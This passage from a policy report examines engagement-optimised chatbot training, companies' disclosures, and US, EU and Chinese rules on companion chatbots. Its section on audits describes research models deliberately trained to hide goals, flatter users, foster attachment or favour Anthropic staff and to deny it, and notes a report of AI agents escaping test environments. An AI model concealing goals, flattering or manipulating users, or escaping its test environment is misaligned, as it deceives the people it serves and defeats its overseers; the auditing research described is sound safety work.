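Post-mortems give reasons that papers leave out, but companies write them only after something has visibly gone wrong. OpenAI expected the changes in its April 2025 update to GPT-4o to be subtle, so it did not announce them in advance. It later admitted that its release notes had contained too little information. Its post-mortem omits the reward weights and the A/B figures.

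OpenAI promised to communicate better about such changes. Its notes now describe many small updates, but rarely describe how it made them. On 3 March 2026 it wrote that a new version of GPT-5.3 Instant "directly reflects user feedback" on tone, relevance and conversational flow. That could mean staff read complaints and fixed the faults, or that the company trained the model on users' clicks.

Leaks have filled some of the gaps. They revealed the head-to-head training on users' choices, known as LUPO, and that version HH had brought more people back each day. But employees tend to remember events better than figures, and readers usually cannot inspect the documents behind their accounts.

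Court discovery, the stage of an American lawsuit in which each side must hand over documents to the other, could produce the originals. But it is slow and covers only documents relevant to the dispute. Courts can also keep commercially sensitive documents sealed, and a settlement may end the case before anyone discusses them in public.

### Audits of models with a hidden goal

Researchers can measure how well an audit works by planting a goal in a model and asking someone else to find it. In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to exploit errors in its reward and to conceal that it was doing so, then had four teams investigate it. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the teams found the hidden objective. Four teams are too few to show how much each kind of access to the model helps, and people can't repeat the exercise once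 they know the answer.

AI agents can repeat an audit as often as researchers like. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes an agent that looked for a model's hidden goal by chatting with the model, searching its training data and using interpretability tools, which turn a model's internal activity into something people can read. A single agent found the goal in 13 per cent of attempts, and often failed because it fixed on an early theory. Running many agents and combining their findings raised this to 42 per cent. Anthropic reports that the data search and the interpretability tools were "key to winning", but ordinary users have neither. The company developed the agent on the same model it used for the test, so the agent might do worse on an unfamiliar one.

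*AuditBench* covers many more models and gives a more mixed picture. Sheshadri and colleagues trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B. Each had one of 14 hidden behaviours and was further trained not to confess to it. An AI investigator questioned each model and then made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. With chat alone, one of the guesses was right in 35.5 per cent of runs. The best additional tool, which used a second model to write many pieces of text for the target to continue, raised this to 58 per cent. The tool doesn't require the target's weights, but it requires sending the target raw text, which consumer apps generally don't allow.

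The best of the tools that used the model's internal activity did worse than the text-continuation tool. With one tool, which altered that activity to make the model more honest, the success rate fell to 22.3 per cent, partly because the models' answers included faults they did not have. None of the 13 set-ups let the investigator search the training data, so *AuditBench* cannot show how much that would have helped.

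Some of the planted behaviours resemble the effects of engagement training. One model covertly steered conversations towards emotional connection to encourage attachment, and another flattered every user. The investigator reliably found both through chat because they appeared in ordinary replies. Chat rarely exposed another model, which gave only positive feedback to people who worked at Anthropic and behaved normally with everyone else. A tool that made this model write the user's side of the conversation exposed it in 29 of 32 runs, because the model invented users who said they worked at Anthropic. The same method might expose a companion chatbot that pleads only with lonely users.

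An investigator can find a behaviour without finding its cause. Sheshadri and colleagues planted each behaviour in two ways, by training on example conversations and on documents that described it. The investigator got full credit for naming the behaviour, without having to work out which method had produced it. A behaviour that builds up gradually from millions of users' reactions may also be harder to find than one that researchers planted.

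### What companies say they optimise for

Some companies openly say they want engagement. Meta's researchers name it as their goal, and MiniMax says it wants to deepen emotional bonds. OpenAI, by contrast, wrote in August 2025 that its goal "isn't to hold your attention", and that it cares more about whether people leave having done what they came for than about time spent or clicks. But the same statement says that OpenAI looks at whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, which is also a measure of engagement.

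When a company says it does not optimise for time spent, it could mean any of several things, and each needs different evidence.

| What the company might mean | What could verify it |
| --- | --- |
| It does not train the model on time spent | The reward models' labels and weights |
| It does not choose between versions by time spent | Release criteria, and a version that staff rejected even though people used it for longer |
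| It does not set targets for time spent | Product goals and the measures that decide staff bonuses |
| Its chatbot does not keep people longer than they would want | Usage distributions, surveys of heavy users and wellbeing measures |

The evidence about OpenAI mostly concerns return visits. Before making its statement about time spent, OpenAI had released HH, which did best in testing partly because people came back to it more. Two months after the statement, an internal memo set a target for daily users. The statement rules out little, since neither the release nor the memo contradicts it.

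OpenAI also announced reminders to take a break during long sessions. Its published example asks whether "this is a good time for a break" and offers the buttons "Keep chatting" and "This was helpful". The company said it would keep adjusting when and how the reminders appear so that they feel natural and helpful. Users could find the reminders unobtrusive and still ignore them. The A/B test results would show whether the reminders shorten sessions, and the criteria for adjusting them would show whether OpenAI intends them to.

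Outsiders can check promises about behaviour more easily than promises about training. In October 2025 OpenAI added a section called "Respect real-world ties" to its Model Spec, discouraging language that could contribute to isolation or emotional reliance on the chatbot. An auditor can test the chatbot's replies against that section. But good results would not reveal the training reward, which matters more as advertising grows. *OpenAI's New Business Model*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, raises the question of how users could trust a model to put accuracy before profit if its training served advertising revenue. A list of the rewards and their weights would largely answer that question.

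### The case for secrecy

Privacy is the best reason to withhold conversations, because people can sometimes be identified even after their names are removed. But most of the records that would settle how a chatbot was trained contain no conversations. Reward weights and release criteria do not include information about individuals. Usage distributions could expose someone if they described the heaviest user in a small country, but a company can avoid this by grouping users into bands of at least a few hundred people.

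Companies can also reasonably claim that training methods are trade secrets. A rival would want to know, for example, which conversations worked best in Meta's reinforcement learning. Yet Meta published that result, along with much of its method and an account of its failed version 12. Three of the paper's authors had moved to OpenAI or xAI by the time it appeared, so some of the expertise had already reached competitors. The absolute usage figures that Meta withheld would be less useful to a rival trying to copy its training. They could still reveal something about Meta's business, but they would reveal less if published a year late.

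The third argument is that people will game whatever a company discloses. Han and colleagues describe user feedback as "occasionally adversarial", and rare signals are especially easy to distort. Meta's users normally give about 1,000 hearts per million responses, so a group that added another 1,000 would double the total. This risk is a good reason not to publish exactly how a company filters suspicious feedback, but a weaker reason to hide that hearts are part of the reward, since anyone who wants to influence a chatbot will probably try the buttons first.

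A developer that knows an auditor's exact prompts can game the test by training its chatbot to behave well only on those prompts. This risk justifies keeping the auditor's prompts secret, but it doesn't justify keeping the company's training records secret.

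## Requiring disclosure

Several laws now require chatbot companies to disclose information about their products, but lawmakers were mostly concerned with issues other than engagement, such as suicide, copyright and users mistaking a chatbot for a person. Most of these disclosures therefore reveal little about whether a company has tuned its model for excessive engagement. Users get short notices and the public gets summaries, but regulators can demand internal records.

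### Notices to users

The New York State Senate's *Notifications* (2025) requires operators of AI companions to remind every user, adult or child, that they are not talking to a human, even if the user already knows. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), usually called SB 243, requires less for adults and more for minors. In the EU, Article 50 of the AI Act covers all kinds of chatbots.

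| Rule | Who must get the notice | When | Content |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| New York | Every user of an AI companion | At the start of an interaction (once a day is enough), then at least every three hours if it continues | The user is not communicating with a human |
| SB 243, general rule | Users, if a reasonable person would be misled into thinking the chatbot is human | No interval | The chatbot is artificially generated and not human |
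| SB 243, minors | Users the operator knows are minors | At least every three hours in a continuing interaction, by default | Take a break; the chatbot is artificially generated and not human |
| EU AI Act, Article 50(1) | People who interact directly with an AI system, unless it is obvious | At the first interaction at the latest | The user is interacting with an AI system |

Only California's rule for minors requires a reminder to take a break. The same law, SB 243, also requires operators to warn users that companion chatbots may not be suitable for some minors. It defines a companion chatbot by what the system can do, including whether it can meet a user's social needs, so a general assistant may be covered even if its maker never calls it a companion.

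Article 50 has applied since 2 August 2026, when most of the AI Act's rules took effect, according to the European Commission (2026). Disclosure is not required when it is obvious that a person is dealing with an AI. The test is whether a reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect person would realise this, according to the compliance company TrustArc. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard reports that the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) place AI companions within the rule. The guidelines give an internal assistant for trained staff as one example of an obvious case. The maker of an app advertised as an "AI friend" might argue that its product is also obviously an AI.

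Twelve American states have passed companion chatbot laws, and all twelve require companies to tell users that they are talking to an AI, according to *What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026). The laws in New York, California and Hawaii are in force, and the other nine take effect in 2027.

None of these notices would reveal engagement tuning, because a company would show the same words whether it had trained its chatbot on heart reactions, annotators' opinions or neither.

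The three-hour interval also misses most use. In the MIT and OpenAI trial, the heaviest user averaged 28 minutes a day, so a three-hour reminder would rarely have appeared. SB 243 doesn't define a "continuing" interaction, so a fifteen-year-old who chats for two hours and fifty minutes, has dinner and then chats for as long again might never see a reminder.

Notices could still be worthwhile if they reduced use or attachment, but the nearest evidence is discouraging. Cheng and colleagues found that telling people their advice came from an AI did not weaken the effect of flattery on their judgement. Their experiment did not measure time spent or attachment, and did not test a repeated notice.

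Operators could easily test the reminders. The New York and California rules set only a maximum interval between reminders, so an operator could randomly assign some users to a reminder every hour and others to one every three hours, then compare how long each group stays and how they feel a month later.

### Reports to the public

From 1 July 2027, SB 243 requires operators to report each year to California's Office of Suicide Prevention, which will post the data online. An operator must state:

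- how many times it referred users to a crisis service in the previous calendar year;
- its protocols for detecting, removing and responding to users' suicidal thoughts;
- its protocols for preventing the chatbot from responding about suicidal thoughts or actions.

The law also allows the report to include "only the information listed", so an operator cannot use it to volunteer its training objective or usage figures, including its number of users. If a company with 100,000 users and one with 10 million each reported 5,000 referrals, readers could not tell from the reports that the first had made one referral for every 20 users and the second one for every 2,000. A year-on-year rise would be just as hard to interpret, since it could come from more users, longer conversations, a more sensitive detector or more people in distress.

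Earlier drafts of SB 243 would have required more disclosure. A California Assembly analysis describes requirements for regular third-party audits, a summary of their findings, and reports on how often suicidal thoughts came up, including when the chatbot had prompted them. The drafts also addressed engagement-maximising design directly. Another California Legislature analysis records support from the American Academy of Pediatrics in California and opposition from an industry coalition led by TechNet. The final law does not require audits, and it requires reports on the number of referrals rather than on the conversations that led to them.

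The EU's main public disclosure duty, in Article 53 of the AI Act, requires providers of general-purpose models, such as the ones behind ChatGPT and Gemini, to publish a summary of the content they used for training. This is mainly useful to copyright holders who want to know whether a company used their work. The summary can show that a company trained on its users' conversations, but not whether the company rewarded the model for keeping those users talking.

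More usefully, the same article requires providers to keep technical documentation for regulators, though the public does not see it. Under Annex XI of the Act, the documentation must include the training methods, the main design choices and the reasons for them, and what the model is designed to optimise for. An honest answer to that last item would nearly settle whether a company had trained for engagement.

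The disclosure requirement may not cover companion apps built on someone else's model. Under the European Commission's guidelines, a company that fine-tunes an existing model generally becomes a provider in its own right only if it uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. Engagement tuning takes far less than that, and Chai's 2023 method did not change the chatbot's weights.

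Developers also publish system cards, voluntary reports that describe a new model's abilities and safety test results. A card could state the reward weights and the A/B results, but the developer chooses what to include. Cards tend to accompany major releases, but engagement tuning can arrive in a small update. OpenAI released the flattering version of GPT-4o in April 2025, when the model was almost a year old.

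### What the FTC asked for

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has asked companies better questions than any of these laws require them to answer. On 11 September 2025 it sent orders to seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Character.AI's developer, under section 6(b) of the FTC Act. This section lets the agency demand information for a study without accusing anyone of breaking the law. The commissioners approved the orders 3–0.

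The FTC's *Order to File a Special Report* includes several items about engagement. Each company has 45 days to reply, and a company official must swear to the answers. The order's definition of an AI companion includes chatbots that offer educational or professional advice, so a different label does not exempt general assistants.

| What the company must provide | What the answer could reveal |
| --- | --- |
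| Any link it has drawn between revenue and measures of engagement | Whether longer use makes it more money |
| Plans and features meant to make chats longer or more frequent, including presentations to investors | Whether staff set out to increase use |
| Minutes and sessions per user each month, by age group, at the median and the 75th and 95th percentiles | How unevenly people use the product, and whether children use it more |
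| How it trained and fine-tuned the model, and how it uses system prompts and memory | The training objective, if the description is detailed enough |
| The measures and thresholds for deploying each version, and the job titles of those who approved it | What a version had to achieve before release |
| Research on what changes session length or engagement, including A/B tests | What the company knew when it chose between versions |

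The FTC also asked for documents about concerns raised by employees. Most of its requests go back to January 2022, so they cover the whole history of ChatGPT. If OpenAI answered fully, the agency probably now holds the A/B test figures for version HH that the company left out of its post-mortem, along with any written warnings from staff.

The order has two gaps. It does not mention reward models or their weights, so a company might describe its fine-tuning at length without disclosing those weights. The 95th percentile is also too low to reveal a change among the heaviest users.

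The public has seen none of the answers so far. Miller and Swift (2026), in *US FTC's study on chatbot industry could shape future legislation, Ferguson says*, reported that the study was still "forthcoming" on 23 June 2026, more than nine months after the orders. FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson told them the study could give lawmakers evidence to weigh against anecdotes and would inform the agency's own enforcement. Such reports often take years, according to DLA Piper's *AI companion bots* (2025).

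Even the FTC's finished report may not identify which company did what, because the agency must present confidential commercial information in aggregate or anonymously. Readers might learn, for example, that four of the seven companies chose between versions by session length, but not which four. Such a finding would help lawmakers but wouldn't help parents choose an app.

The agency has since opened a separate investigation of OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies over risks to consumers, which it confirmed on 30 September 2026, according to CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks*. The report mentions AI agents that escaped from test environments. It is unclear whether the investigation also covers engagement.

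### Europe's powers to inspect

The European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. Article 91 lets it demand a provider's technical documentation, including the statement of what the model is designed to optimise for. It can also evaluate the model itself under Article 92, with access to the source code if necessary, when the documents are not enough to judge compliance or when it is investigating a systemic risk.

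These powers would be enough for the Commission to find an engagement reward if it looked for one. But Article 53 does not forbid training for engagement, so a provider that properly documented its engagement reward would comply. The Commission must also protect trade secrets, so the public might not learn about the reward.

The Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law for online platforms and search engines, deals more with effects on users. On 31 August 2026 the European Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine, a category for services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. OpenAI must comply with the additional duties by January 2027, according to the Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*. It must then assess and reduce systemic risks, including harm to minors and to users' physical and mental wellbeing,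 and pay for independent audits.

It is not settled whether this covers ordinary conversation. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, explain that the designation rests on ChatGPT's search function, which has 159.1 million users in the EU, but many chats don't involve a web search. They suggest that the chat function could count as a "related system", which OpenAI would have to include in its risk assessment. If the Commission disagrees, OpenAI could assess how ChatGPT picks its news sources without assessing how it responds to lonely users.

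Researchers will also gain access to data. Those vetted by regulators can request internal data under Article 40(4) to study systemic risks or the company's efforts to reduce them. AlgorithmWatch, a German non-profit, is already using this route to investigate whether Google's AI summaries take readers away from news sites. Someone studying ChatGPT could request the distribution of daily use before and after an update, though OpenAI could ask the regulator to amend a request that would expose trade secrets. Researchers without vetting have a right under Article 40(12) to data publicly accessible on the service's interface. This is valuable for studying social networks, where posts are public, but of little use for studying private conversations.

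Dedicated companion apps are outside this system for now. ChatGPT was the first generative AI service to be designated, according to Pinsent Masons' *ChatGPT designated as 'very large online search engine' in the EU*, so no companion app was designated before it. Few are likely to reach 45 million monthly users in the EU. Chai, for example, had about 1.4 million daily users worldwide when its founder spoke to Latent Space. Meta's characters may be an exception. They appear inside Instagram, which the Commission designated in 2023, so Meta may have to include them in Instagram's risk assessment.

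### A short model disclosure

A useful public disclosure could fit on one page. The example below is for an invented chatbot. A real disclosure would give the usage figures for adults and minors separately.

| Item | Example answer |
| --- | --- |
| User signals, and what the company uses them for | Predicted replies and thumbs-up: choosing training examples and scoring responses. Return visits: choosing between versions |
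| Influence of these signals on the reward | Removing them changes the top-scoring response in 18% of 10,000 sampled conversations |
| Release rule | Daily users must not fall; accuracy must not fall by more than 1%; the safety team can block a release |
| Conflicts in the past year | Released one version that increased both use and flattery; rejected none that increased use |
| Minutes per day, before and after the latest version | Median: 12, then 12. 95th percentile: 70, then 74. 99.9th percentile: 310, then 395 |
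| Instructions and app features meant to prolong use or bring people back | A daily notification; nothing in the system prompt |
| Effect on wellbeing, compared between versions | Not measured |

A reader would learn that the company trains on engagement, that this often affects which response the training favours, and that the latest version increased use mostly among people who were already chatting for five hours a day. This would help a regulator or researcher decide what to investigate, but it would not prove that the use is excessive, because the company has not checked whether those people are better or worse off.

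The first item covers every use of the signals because a question about reinforcement learning alone would be easy to evade, as Meta's work on its characters shows.

The second item replaces the reward weights, which are hard to interpret on their own. To calculate it, a company takes several candidate responses to each of 10,000 prompts, scores them with the full reward and again without the engagement part, and counts how often the top-scoring response changes. The candidates must come from the model as it was before reinforcement learning, because a finished model may end every candidate with a teaser, and removing the reward for teasers would then not change the ranking.

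### Cost

Most of this would take little extra work. A company that runs A/B tests already has the usage figures and the release rule, and the seven companies that received the FTC's order have had to compile much of the rest. Recalculating the scores requires no new training. The paperwork could become tedious for a company that, like Meta, releases a new version every few weeks. A quarterly disclosure covering all versions released since the previous disclosure would be enough, with an earlier one if use by the heaviest users jumped.

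Measuring wellbeing is the expensive part. For an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference between two versions, at the usual 5 per cent level of significance, a company needs roughly this many people to answer a survey:

people per version = 16 ÷ *d*²

Here *d* is the size of the difference in standard deviations. Kirk and colleagues found a gap of 0.06 in emotional health between emotional and political conversations, and detecting a gap that small would take about 4,400 people per version. Detecting a difference of 0.2 would take 400. OpenAI or Meta could survey 9,000 users without much trouble, but an app with 20,000 users probably could not, so smaller companies should be free to answer "not measured". That answer is also informative, particularly if a company keeps giving it for years while its app grows.

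### Objections

The disclosure leaves out the reward model, the exact weights and the training conversations, which a rival would need to copy the method. Companies will still say that it reveals trade secrets.

A company could also make its reward sound better by renaming it, for example from "predicted reply" to "predicted satisfaction", without changing the model. The form should therefore require the user action behind each label, such as "the user sent another message within ten minutes". It is easier to prove that such a statement is false than that a name is misleading.

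In the United States, a company might argue that the duty to disclose compels speech and so violates the First Amendment. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), a federal appeals court blocked parts of a California law that made social media companies report how they defined and moderated categories such as hate speech. Figures for minutes of use are more factual than those reports, and courts have generally been more willing to accept factual disclosures about a product. Requiring a company to say whether its chatbot is "excessively engaging" would be much harder to defend, which is a good reason to ask for figures and let readers make that judgement.

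Another objection is that states may create too many different rules. In *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, published by the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, an American think tank, Ambrose (2026) counts nearly 100 state chatbot safety bills and warns of a patchwork that complicates compliance without protecting children. Ambrose opposes blanket bans and age verification but favours transparency. The risk of a patchwork is a reason for states to use the same disclosure form, because twelve slightly different definitions of a session would raise compliance costs and make the figures impossible to compare.

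Few users would read the disclosure page, and those most attached to a chatbot may be the least interested in it. It would mainly serve researchers, journalists and regulators, who can compare companies and track the figures over time. Their attention might embarrass some companies into changing their practices. But a duty to disclose an objective does not limit how far a company can pursue it, so others could truthfully report that their heaviest users are chatting for longer and that they have not measured the effect, and then carry on as before.

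## Restricting how chatbots are designed

A company can continue engagement tuning after disclosing it, so some lawmakers have begun to ban engagement techniques themselves. Most of the new rules protect only minors, and several American ones take effect on 1 January 2027. The rules mainly restrict what a chatbot tells a user, such as "please don't go", and rarely regulate the training reward that led to such messages.

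### The state companion laws

Ten of the twelve state companion laws impose extra duties when the user is a minor. According to Tobey and colleagues, these duties generally include taking "reasonable measures" to prevent chatbots from using manipulative engagement techniques, such as offering points, and from fostering emotional dependency, for example by discouraging users from asking adults for help. The exceptions are Rhode Island's law and New York's 2025 law, though New York has since passed a much stricter one.

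Washington's list of banned techniques is unusually detailed. The Washington State Legislature's *Engrossed Substitute House Bill 2225* (2026) applies from 1 January 2027 when an operator knows that a user is a minor, or directs its chatbot at minors. The operator must take reasonable measures to prohibit "manipulative engagement techniques" that cause the chatbot to "engage in or prolong an emotional relationship". The law gives eight examples:

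- prompting the user to return for emotional support or companionship;
- excessive praise "designed to foster emotional attachment or prolong use";
- imitating a romantic partner;
- simulating distress, loneliness, guilt or abandonment when the user wants to leave, cut down or delete their account;
- promoting isolation from family and friends, or exclusive reliance on the chatbot;
- encouraging minors to keep things from parents or other trusted adults;
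- discouraging breaks, or suggesting that the minor needs to return often;
- asking for gifts or purchases to keep the relationship going.

Oregon's *Senate Bill 1546* (2026) takes effect on the same day. It requires operators to take reasonable measures to stop a companion from giving minors rewards or affirmations "with the purpose of reinforcing behavior or maximizing the time" they spend with it. Rewards here are things the user receives, such as daily virtual currency, not the scores used to train a model. An operator can deny having that purpose, so a case might depend on internal documents, such as a presentation showing that the daily currency lengthened sessions.

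Oregon also restricts attempts to arouse guilt or sympathy when a minor says goodbye. But neither Oregon nor Washington mentions the tactic that kept people longest in De Freitas and colleagues' experiment, which was to make them curious by saying, "But before you go, I want to say one more thing." Oregon's wording doesn't cover appeals to curiosity. Washington's list is not exhaustive, so a prosecutor could argue that the law covers this tactic, but would have to show that it prolongs an emotional relationship and not just a conversation.

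The Future of Privacy Forum's *Comparison Chart* (2026) describes Oregon's definition of a companion as narrower than Washington's. Oregon's law covers only products designed to simulate a relationship by remembering past conversations, asking unprompted emotional questions and sustaining a personal dialogue. A general assistant that never asks about feelings unprompted might not be covered. Washington's law covers any chatbot that gives human-like responses and can sustain a relationship over several conversations, apart from some listed exceptions such as narrow teaching tools.

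Both bills were stricter when introduced. Washington's early text required operators to prohibit the techniques outright, and Oregon's *SB 1546* originally had a flat ban on engagement rewards. The "reasonable measures" standard suits a product whose output nobody can fully predict. A company that tests for pleading and retrains the model if it finds any could comply even if the model still pleads occasionally. A company that rewarded its model for getting replies and never checked how the model got them would have a harder time calling its measures reasonable, so the two laws could indirectly restrict training.

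Connecticut instead forbids offering a companion to minors if it is "reasonably foreseeable" that the bot "is capable of" certain harmful interactions, as Tobey and colleagues explain. This test is hard to meet because a determined user can get a language model to produce almost anything. California lawmakers passed a similar test in *AB 1064* (2025), but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill because he feared it could amount to a total ban for minors.

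### New York's twelve unsafe features

New York's new law leaves out "reasonable measures". Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 28 October 2026 (Levy, 2026, *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*), and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. *S. 9051--B* (New York State Senate, 2026) lists twelve categories of "unsafe AI companion features", including any that produce the listed outputs "at any point" in an interaction.

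| Concern | Features the law restricts |
| --- | --- |
| Posing as a person or friend | Suggesting that the chatbot is human, alive or has emotions; implying a personal or professional relationship, or authority over the user; personal opinions and emotional appeals; deceiving minors about its mechanical nature; similar features that the attorney general adds by regulation |
| Holding the user's attention | Flattery or sycophancy; unsolicited emotional questions; using personal information from an earlier session or from more than twelve hours ago; engagement that overrides safety guardrails |
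| Direct danger | Promoting suicide, self-harm, disordered eating or drug use; encouraging secrecy or isolation; sexual material |

The clause on engagement covers only outputs that "optimize user engagement that supersede the covered AI companion's safety guardrails". Companies may therefore optimise for engagement as long as it doesn't override the guardrails, so the clause places little restriction on a company that has few of them.

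The first version of the bill, the New York State Senate's *S. 9051* (2026), banned only flattery that took priority over the user's safety, but the final law bans flattery of any kind. Lawmakers also dropped that version's ban on chatbots calling themselves "I" or "me" and its right for injured people to sue.

The law covers general assistants as well as companion chatbots, since it applies to any generative AI that people can talk to and that gives "ongoing, adaptive responses". Customer-service and technical-help bots are exempt only if they cannot respond on other topics.

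The restrictions also apply to adults by default. An operator can offer the listed features only to users it has determined to be adults, and it cannot rely solely on what users say about their age. An adult who refuses an age check would therefore get the same chatbot as a child.

The attorney general can seek up to $25,000 per violation and can ask a court to order the company to destroy unlawfully obtained data and any algorithm trained on it. A destruction order could remove a trained model from the market, but it is available only if the company obtained the data unlawfully, regardless of what behaviour it rewarded in training.

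### California's limits on time, memory and data

California now limits how long minors can use a companion chatbot. Newsom signed SB 1119, known as Adam's Law, on 10 September 2026, and most of its duties begin on 1 July 2027. The text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), sets four defaults for users under 18 that only a parent can change:

- no memory of past conversations, with some exceptions for users aged 16 and over;
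- no push notifications;
- one hour at most in a single session;
- two hours a day at most across all of the operator's companion chatbots.

These limits apply regardless of the chatbot's output, so an operator cannot avoid them by retraining it to produce subtler pleas. But they apply equally to a teenager writing a novel with the chatbot and one who has nobody else to talk to, and they don't help with a harmful conversation that lasts ten minutes.

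SB 1119 also requires reasonable measures against fourteen kinds of output. These include discouraging breaks, claiming a special relationship with the child, encouraging reliance for emotional support, and giving praise that is "disproportionate to the context". This wording is more workable than New York's because it lets a chatbot praise a good essay.

The provision that comes closest to addressing engagement-optimised fine-tuning does not mention it. Operators may use a child's personal information from chats only where necessary to provide or maintain a service the child requested, to protect safety and security, or to meet legal obligations. It is hard to argue that answering children's questions requires a chatbot to learn which replies keep them writing. But a company might argue that improving a chatbot is part of maintaining it, or might remove identifying details from the data.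 The provision also does not prevent a company from training a model on adults' behaviour and giving it to children.

SB 1119 deletes the parts of SB 243 that protect known minors, including the reminder every three hours to take a break. The deletion has no delayed start, so it should take effect on 1 January 2027, six months before the replacement protections do. Unless the state closes this gap, California's minors could have fewer protections in the first half of 2027 than they have now.

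The law also requires independent audits, the first by January 2029, but exempts companies with annual revenue below $500 million until 2032. The exemption probably covers most dedicated companion app developers, since all companion apps combined earned far less than $500 million in 2025.

### Federal bills and attempts to override the states

The U.S. Congress has considered its own restrictions. The *Youth AI Privacy Act*, a Senate bill, includes findings on compulsive use and on teenagers' "deep emotional bonds" with chatbots. The GUARD Act, which senators introduced in October 2025, would ban AI companions for minors. A ban would make design rules for children's companions unnecessary, but it would need reliable age checks and a clear distinction between companions and general assistants.

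The federal government has put more effort into stopping states from regulating AI. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year freeze on state AI laws from a budget bill. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The order also called for a national law that would override many of them but spare child safety protections. An executive order alone cannot cancel a state law, so the states' rules stand unless Congress overrides them or a court strikes them down. Levy reported in late October 2026 that Congress was doing little to regulate AI and that states were pressing ahead despite Trump's warnings.

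### The EU's ban on manipulation

The EU already bans some manipulative AI, for adults as well as children. Article 5 of the AI Act has applied since 2 February 2025, and a chatbot must meet several conditions to fall under its main ban on manipulation:

1. It uses subliminal techniques, or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive" ones.
2. The objective or the effect is to distort someone's behaviour materially, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
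3. The person makes a decision they would not otherwise have made.
4. That decision causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm to them or to someone else.

A regulator can rely on the effect without proving that the company intended it. The word "purposefully" could still make the ban harder to apply when a model learned a technique in training and no employee chose it. A second ban covers systems that exploit people's vulnerabilities, even without a manipulative technique. It requires significant harm, and the vulnerability must come from age, disability or a "specific social or economic situation". It is debatable whether loneliness qualifies.

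Most engagement techniques would fail to meet the Act's condition of significant harm. In the farewell experiment, even the most effective tactic kept people for less than two minutes on average. The Act's recitals allow for harm that builds up over time, so a regulator could try to count the combined effect of a year of such delays. But it would have to show how they had affected the user, and no study has followed people for long enough to measure this.

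Roeingh (2026), in *Europe Wants to Regulate AI Friends. But How Do You Curb Dependency?*, points out that lawmakers did not design the AI Act with relationships between people and chatbots in mind. The Digital Services Act bans manipulative interfaces on online platforms, but the European Commission has designated ChatGPT as a search engine.

### The KIDS Act and the Digital Fairness Act

On 17 September 2026, the European Commission proposed the KIDS Act, which is aimed directly at emotional dependence. The Commission's *Proposal for EU KIDS Act* describes it as a way to protect minors from risky digital services and AI systems. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, said chatbots would no longer be able to act as "human friends" to minors, according to Euractiv's *L'EU Kids Act vise les chatbots IA trop amicaux*. The European Parliament and the member states still have to agree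 on the text.

Article 14 would require providers to avoid features and behaviour that simulate relationships in ways "likely to create emotional dependencies". Roeingh explains that the duty covers general chatbots as well as companions if minors can use them. Providers would have to assess the risk before release and, unless they are small, monitor it afterwards. Chatbots could not reuse information from a minor's earlier conversations, except where safety requires it. Social networks, video platforms and games could not switch on an embedded chatbot automatically or display it prominently. This restriction would affect Meta's characters in Instagram.

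This wording could cover a pattern that no list of banned phrases would. Roeingh imagines a companion chatbot that remembers a child was lonely yesterday, says it missed them, and invites them back whenever they feel misunderstood. Each message is harmless on its own. It is hard to predict when such a pattern will create dependence, which may take months to appear and may affect a ten-year-old and a seventeen-year-old differently.

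Experiments could make "likely" more precise. Before a chatbot is released, a regulator could ask for a trial like Kirk and colleagues' comparison of friendly and cold chatbots, and limit how many more people may show signs of dependence. But that trial involved only adults, and running a similar one on lonely teenagers would raise ethical problems.

Article 14 does not expressly address training, even though Roeingh notes that training can make a chatbot agreeable and human-like without anyone designing it as a friend. A provider would still be responsible for the resulting behaviour, so it could not ignore training entirely.

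Adults may get more protection from the Digital Fairness Act, a planned EU consumer law on manipulative and addictive design. The Commission intends to present a draft in December 2026, and Parliament would work on it through 2027, according to Telos' *Protecting children’s minds*. Goutbeek (2026), in a paper for the European Policy Centre, a Brussels think tank, argues that existing EU regulation is insufficient for AI companions and makes three proposals for the new law. Until the Commission publishes its text, it is unclear whether the law will cover a chatbot's replies or only the menus and buttons around them.

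### China's rules on human-like AI

China has gone further than the EU or any American state in regulating a company's aims. In December 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China published draft rules for AI services that imitate human personality and interact with users emotionally. The rules would bar providers from making it a design goal to replace users' social contact, control their psychology or induce dependence. Providers would have to look for signs of dependence and intervene, let people leave easily, and show a reminder to pause after two hours of continuous use. Unlike California's one-hour limit, the reminder would not end the session. Minors would need a guardian's consent to use emotional companionship services.

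The consultation draft also required providers to get separate consent before training on users' conversations. That could interrupt the cycle in which people's chats help make the next version more engaging, although many users would probably consent. The final rules may differ from the draft.

### Comparing the rules

| Rule | Who it protects | What it restricts | Intent or effect | Reach into training |
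| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Washington HB 2225 | Known minors, and minors using chatbots aimed at them | Techniques that prolong an emotional relationship | Mixed; some examples must be "designed to" have the effect | Indirect, through "reasonable measures" |
| Oregon SB 1546 | Users the operator has reason to believe are minors | Engagement rewards, guilt at goodbyes, some false claims | Purpose, for rewards only | Indirect, through "reasonable measures" and evidence of purpose |
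| New York S9051B | Minors, and anyone the operator has not determined to be an adult | Twelve categories of feature | Neither, for most features; the output is enough | Almost none |
| California SB 1119 | Under-18s | Long sessions, notifications, memory, fourteen kinds of output | Neither, for time limits | Partial, through limits on children's data |
| EU AI Act, Article 5 | Everyone | Manipulation and exploiting vulnerabilities | Either, plus likely significant harm | None directly; it bans selling or using the resulting system |
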